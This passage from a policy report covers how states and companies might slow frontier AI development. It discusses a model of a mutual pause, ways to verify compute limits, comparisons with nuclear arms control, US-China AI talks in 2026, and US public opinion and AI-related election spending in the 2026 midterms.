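A state that thought superintelligence might kill everyone would surely put *C* above 2, so in this model it would agree to pause. A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If *W* is 0.5, evenly matched rivals can both pause even if they consider a catastrophe no worse than total defeat.

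The result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk. In the model, the same number sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, so lowering the risk also lowers the advantage. But a government may believe that racing is both fast and fairly safe. If racing gave the same advantage with a risk of only 1.5 percent, evenly matched rivals would need a *C* of about 16.6, rather than 0.76, before a joint pause could hold.

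The model also assumes that a pause is temporary and makes superintelligence completely safe, and that one state still wins the prize afterwards. Under a permanent ban, neither state would win it. Both states in the model put the same value on *C*, but in reality a government that took the danger lightly could race against one that took it seriously.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to expect greater harm from losing control of AI. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the safety institutes that several countries set up. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and has repeatedly dismissed the danger, so this is weak evidence of what the current US government thinks. Fudenberg and Koh found that, for companies, trust matters most when the danger is moderate, and they think this might also apply to competition between two countries.

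### How states could check on each other

Even if two states both wanted to pause AI development, each would need a way to verify that the other had paused. This was the main point of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies. Its signatories, who included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for a pause.

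As with agreements between companies, the most practical thing to check is computing power, and it helps that few manufacturers can make the chips.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Who owns enough advanced chips for a large training run | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip is doing | Sales and customs records exist, but no international register |
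| Inspecting data centres | The number and type of chips, and records of large jobs | Undeclared sites and falsified records | Possible now if the host agrees; ways to check a job without exposing its secrets need more research |
| Monitoring power use | Large sites, from satellite images, heat and electricity supply | Small sites, and whether the chips are training models or serving customers | Available now |
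| Reporting by insiders | Hidden projects and false records | Projects known only to a small, loyal team | Legal protection in some places, but little for someone reporting to a foreign government |

A rough calculation suggests that monitoring power use can reveal the largest training runs but miss smaller ones that produce models almost as capable. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ calculations in 90 days. Training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations by Epoch AI's estimate, which would occupy about 21,000 chips for three months. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 30 megawatts, as much as 25,000 US homes, which is hard to hide. Kimi K2.5, which is almost as capable, would have needed fewer than 1,900 chips and under 3 megawatts, which an ordinary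 data centre could supply without attracting attention.

Each method covers some of the others' gaps. A satellite can find a large site, inspectors can see what is in it, and an insider can report what managers hid from the inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips and monitoring devices attached to them. But many of these technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. For now, states could probably detect a rival's largest training runs, but not a determined effort to train efficiently in secret.

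### Comparison with nuclear arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons even though they deeply distrusted each other. Missile silos and bombers are large enough for satellites to photograph, and each side could check the other's declared numbers on the ground. New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 18 inspections a year until it expired in February 2026. Inspectors can also count advanced chips, but a model is a file that anyone can copy onto a small drive. Inspectors for an AI treaty would have to look at what the chips were doing, which is much more intrusive than counting missiles.

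Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but nearly all of those close to the frontier are now in the United States and China. This is encouraging, because those two governments could control most of the danger, just as two governments own most of the world's nuclear warheads. They could do so only while frontier AI remained expensive, and each would have to make several private companies comply.

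The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is commercial value. Businesses don't depend on nuclear warheads, so the superpowers could give some up without much harm to their economies. A limit on AI would cost companies revenue and could delay medical discoveries. Civilian nuclear power is a closer parallel, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with this by promising countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. An AI agreement could similarly leave ordinary uses of AI alone and share the benefits of safe systems.

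Without inspections, a state can sign a treaty and break it undetected. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no system for checking compliance, and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme in laboratories that could pass for civilian ones.

### Four ways to restrain a rival

Several groups have proposed a treaty, with terms ranging from a temporary halt to shared limits on training. A treaty could restrain both sides at once without either having to threaten the other. Its main weakness is that any fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models as methods improve. If the computing power required keeps halving every eight months, the rate mentioned earlier, the number of chips needed for a model like GPT-5 would fall from 21,000 to about 330 in four years. A treaty based on large data centres could give safety researchers several more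 years, but it would need tighter limits and more inspections over time.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another with threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI. The sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and end with strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each state expected sabotage, none would gain from a dash for superintelligence.

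A threat like this deters only if a state can see when its rival is getting close and is willing to act. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. Nuclear deterrence also works because everyone recognises a nuclear attack, while AI progress is gradual and often hidden. The threat might therefore fail to prevent a real danger, or lead to war over a false alarm. Sabotage seems more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement, which would at least define what counts as a violation.

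Export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country use part of it for safety work and negotiate from a stronger position. This argument makes sense only if the government uses the lead that way. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration would, and point out that a US monopoly on advanced AI could also help a dictator in the United States.

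The controls may also weaken over time. Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips, the best it can buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. Chips made in China would be harder for outsiders to count, so controls that preserve a lead today could make a treaty harder to verify later. Amodei wants to keep the controls while pursuing cooperation. That is possible, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how the controls relate to cooperation among the questions that any dialogue has to settle.

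A hotline is a much smaller commitment. It lets one government warn the other about a dangerous incident, and could stop either from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack. But it does nothing to slow a race, and it helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his US counterpart. A government may also hesitate to report an AI accident if doing so would reveal a weakness or an unannounced capability.

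Rendall and colleagues think it may be more practical to steer AI towards uses that favour defenders than to restrict its capabilities. This would ease the security dilemma because a state that can protect itself has less to fear from a rival's progress. Nobody yet knows how far developers can shift the balance towards defence.

### What the two governments have done

Britain brought the United States and China together at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories accepted no limits on development. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

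When direct talks between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed in 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described talks on AI held shortly before Xi visited Washington in September. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold AI talks in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but some experts considered the working groups important because they could keep problems from escalating.

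The governments described the agreement in different words. The White House calls AI "super intelligence" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said that the two leaders had agreed to use this term. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. An agreement to limit superintelligence would need a much more precise definition than either term provides.

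The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. The plans contained no commitment to slow development. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

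At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any major military action that uses AI. This addresses one way a crisis could escalate, but it does not limit how fast either country builds more capable AI. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a weapon may look the same from outside whether or not a person approves its decisions.

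The two leaders plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The G20 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed common principles for AI in 2019, but these are voluntary and do not cover the pace of development. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new US chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test relations in the meantime.

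## Public opinion and its effect on policy

Governments and companies can slow AI development more easily if they expect the public to support them. Polls suggest most Americans would support a slowdown, but it is much less clear how many would vote, spend or work differently because of that view.

### What people think

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China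 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters therefore seem less persuaded than politicians that the United States must keep racing because China will.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". Someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider unlikely, however. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June, in which only 27 percent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The Quinnipiac poll also gave people four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful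 systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

The choice of answers can change the result a great deal. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys based on random samples, including these two:

| | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3,488 US adults, online panel | 1,397 US adults, by telephone |
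| Question | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives |
| Positive | 9% | 34% |
| Negative | 52% | 55% |
| Middle option | 37% chose "equally" | None offered |

Pew offered a middle option and Quinnipiac did not, but this alone would explain the difference in their results only if about 25 points of Pew's middle group leaned positive and just 3 points leaned negative. The questions also covered different subjects, and people may expect AI to be useful to them personally while disliking its spread. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so that overall result is more reliable than any single percentage.

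Opinion also varies between regions. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports a survey of 32 countries in which people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. People who use AI a lot are not necessarily happier about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Worry about jobs is more widespread. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about employment and inequality across 37 countries. Public pressure to slow down is therefore likely to be stronger on US developers than on many Asian ones, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out over AI.

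### How much it matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue influences people's votes, and it can be low even when opinion is lopsided. In The Argument's survey, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it as a top issue, and only about 2 percent thought so and did name it. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

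Senior congressional staff had much the same impression. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three percent chose the cost of living and 6 percent chose AI or data centres.

By November, data centres at least had become more important to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor in their vote. Yet in an NBC poll the month before, only 3 percent had called them the country's most important issue. The figures are compatible because a voter can weigh several major factors but name only one top issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that voters' main complaint about data centres is the price of electricity, which makes them a cost-of-living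 issue. None of this shows that the safety of AI models decided many votes.

### What people are worried about

When pollsters ask about several dangers at once, people are usually most concerned about everyday harms. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84 percent of Americans were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development, but only 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In an April 2026 Fox News poll about AI specifically, 63 percent of voters thought it hurt privacy and 13 percent thought it helped, while 56 percent thought it hurt job creation and 21 percent thought it helped (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Concern about AI is rising among young adults, and Park (2026) describes them as worried about losing work to it in *Young adults in the U.S. are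 increasingly wary of AI*.

People oppose data centres more because of household bills than because of the AI they run. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent water use.

Loss of control still concerns many people. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control as protecting workers. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. A politician who follows the polls would probably address jobs, children and electricity before loss of control.

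### From opinion to a slower race

Public opinion can affect **legislation** if politicians expect voters to punish them for ignoring it. For example, NOTUS reports that two attempts in Congress in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws failed because of bipartisan opposition. Before the Senate voted on the first attempt, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise, saying that Congress should not block state protections before it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online. Concern about children's safety therefore helped preserve the states' power to regulate frontier AI as well. Public opinion was only one influence, since governors and state attorneys general also had their own authority to defend.

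**Consumers** could reward careful developers by switching to them. At the end of February 2026, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, just after Anthropic had refused the military unrestricted use of its models and OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Some users were evidently choosing on principle, though the publicity alone would have brought in others. Switching also moves money between developers without reducing the total spent on AI. There is little sign that people are giving up AI. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using it more even as their views of it became more negative.

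**Staff** are in a stronger position because they are hard to replace. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. *Pacing the Frontier* is the nearest equivalent employee statement on the speed of AI development, and some people credited it for the pauses in the summer of 2026.

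**Local opposition** affects the supply of computing power. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a planned data centre that reports had linked to Amazon, but the developer went ahead with plans to build outside the city limits. In November 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or stricter zoning. The magazine Reason counts only two defeats for opponents of data centres.

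A local ban on new data centers applies to every developer, as a common rule would, but only in one place. Developers can still build in the next county, another state or another country. A ban also does more harm to companies that still need sites than to those that already have them. Local measures would have to spread across whole states before they slowed the race much, and even then developers could spend their scarcer chips on capabilities and cut back on safety research.

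### Organised money and diffuse concern

A few companies can defeat a law that most people want. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety law would cost each of four developers $1 billion a year and would be worth $25 a year to each of 260 million US adults. The public would gain $6.5 billion a year and the companies would lose $4 billion, so the law would be worth having.

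Each company, however, would find it worthwhile to spend $20 million fighting the bill if that raised the chance of defeating it by more than two percentage points. A citizen who spent two hours studying the bill and writing to Congress would probably give up more than $25 worth of time, and the letter would almost certainly make no difference. The citizen would also benefit if other people did the work instead. The public therefore has a collective action problem much like the one between developers.

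Voting is easier than lobbying, but a single vote has to cover every issue, so AI companies face less pressure from voters when AI is a low priority for them. Political spending also has the most influence when few people are paying attention. However, AI companies do not all support the same policies.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the election money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants lighter regulation and a national framework instead of state laws. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By June it had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

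Public First, a rival network, supports AI safety rules. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that the nonprofit later announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that $21.3 million of this was spent on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill. Fortune (2026) gives a higher total of $27 million for the race, with $19 million from groups supporting Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him.

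Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had no large AI backer and promised not to take direction from either side. Supporters of regulation had spent more than twice as much as the industry, so the result doesn't show that the industry can buy a seat. Bores thought the spending had at least made AI a bigger issue.

| Contest | How AI came into it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th district | Rival AI groups spent up to $27 million | Bores, the author of an AI safety bill, lost |
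| South Carolina, general election | AI super PACs' largest bet of the general election | Their side lost |
| Governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia | Democratic candidates took a hard line on data centres | Democrats won all three from Republicans |
| 41 local ballot measures | Voters decided on data centres directly | Opponents of data centres won 39 |

After the primaries, the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that super PACs changed tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election while holding $34 million in cash. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.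 Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

Win rates are a poor guide to influence. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, as had 10 of the 11 backed by Public First Action. Both groups are more likely to have chosen candidates who were already expected to win than to have swayed so many races. Both groups helped Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then proposed federal legislation to regulate data centres, so the industry's support had not secured his agreement on everything.

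Results in close races are more informative. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI groups with those of the cryptocurrency industry. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), a fuller analysis nine days later, reports that the groups won every race that was already safe for their side.

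Some of those losses had little to do with AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress and Republicans were unpopular on many issues, so groups that backed Republicans would have done badly anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points to the three governorships. In a poll for the campaign group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres. The local measures are the best evidence of what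 voters wanted, because they dealt with no other issue.

The industry keeps some influence even when it loses elections. Leading the Future can spend its remaining money on lobbying or the next primaries, and a member of Congress who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores may hesitate to write a similar bill.

### President Trump's change of tone

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord with six companies, and on 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements"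 needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Trump went from denying the danger to calling it manageable, while his opposition to strict rules changed little. With an election five weeks away, he had political reasons to soften his language. Ortutay and Sanders report that in late September, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and a majority of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

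The evidence that opinion caused the change is only circumstantial. In the same weeks, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower progress, OpenAI paused training after a security failure, and Trump discussed AI with Xi Jinping. Any of these could have influenced him. He also kept praising data centres, and according to Reason he was perhaps the only national politician who did. If he had been following the polls closely, he would probably have dropped that position first, because it was the one voters most visibly disliked.

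### Whether public pressure helps

Public support can make it politically safer for legislators to restrain AI development. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9 percent opposed them, so a legislator who votes for such standards runs little risk of offending voters. Either party could also gain by taking up the issue, since 39 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither to handle AI well.

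Companies may benefit too. If they all expect a law that will bind their rivals, each loses less by preparing for it early. In an assurance game, that expectation could be enough for them to slow down together before any law passes.

But voters can get what they ask for without making AI much safer. A law that made data-centre owners pay for their own power lines would address the most common complaint about data centres without changing the competition between AI developers. Legislators can also satisfy broad support for "guardrails" with weak ones, because few voters will check whether a law covers models that a company uses only internally. Industry groups can accept a law's popular label and concentrate on influencing its details, where, by Olson's argument, they have the greatest advantage.

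Voters might also come to care strongly about AI only after a crisis, a worry Kobe Yank-Jacobs raised when discussing the survey for The Argument. Legislators would then act quickly, perhaps against whatever had caused the last accident. Voters' views on particular remedies are also unsettled. Most oppose banning automation in most industries, but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

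A partisan split would make lasting rules harder to pass. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. The share has since risen to 61 percent among liberals but is 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026.

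Republicans and Democrats differ less on the pace of AI than on its danger, and in the CBS exit polls most people who voted Republican opposed a data centre in their area. That leaves room for agreement, but it may not last. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republican legislators will find it harder to help override a veto.
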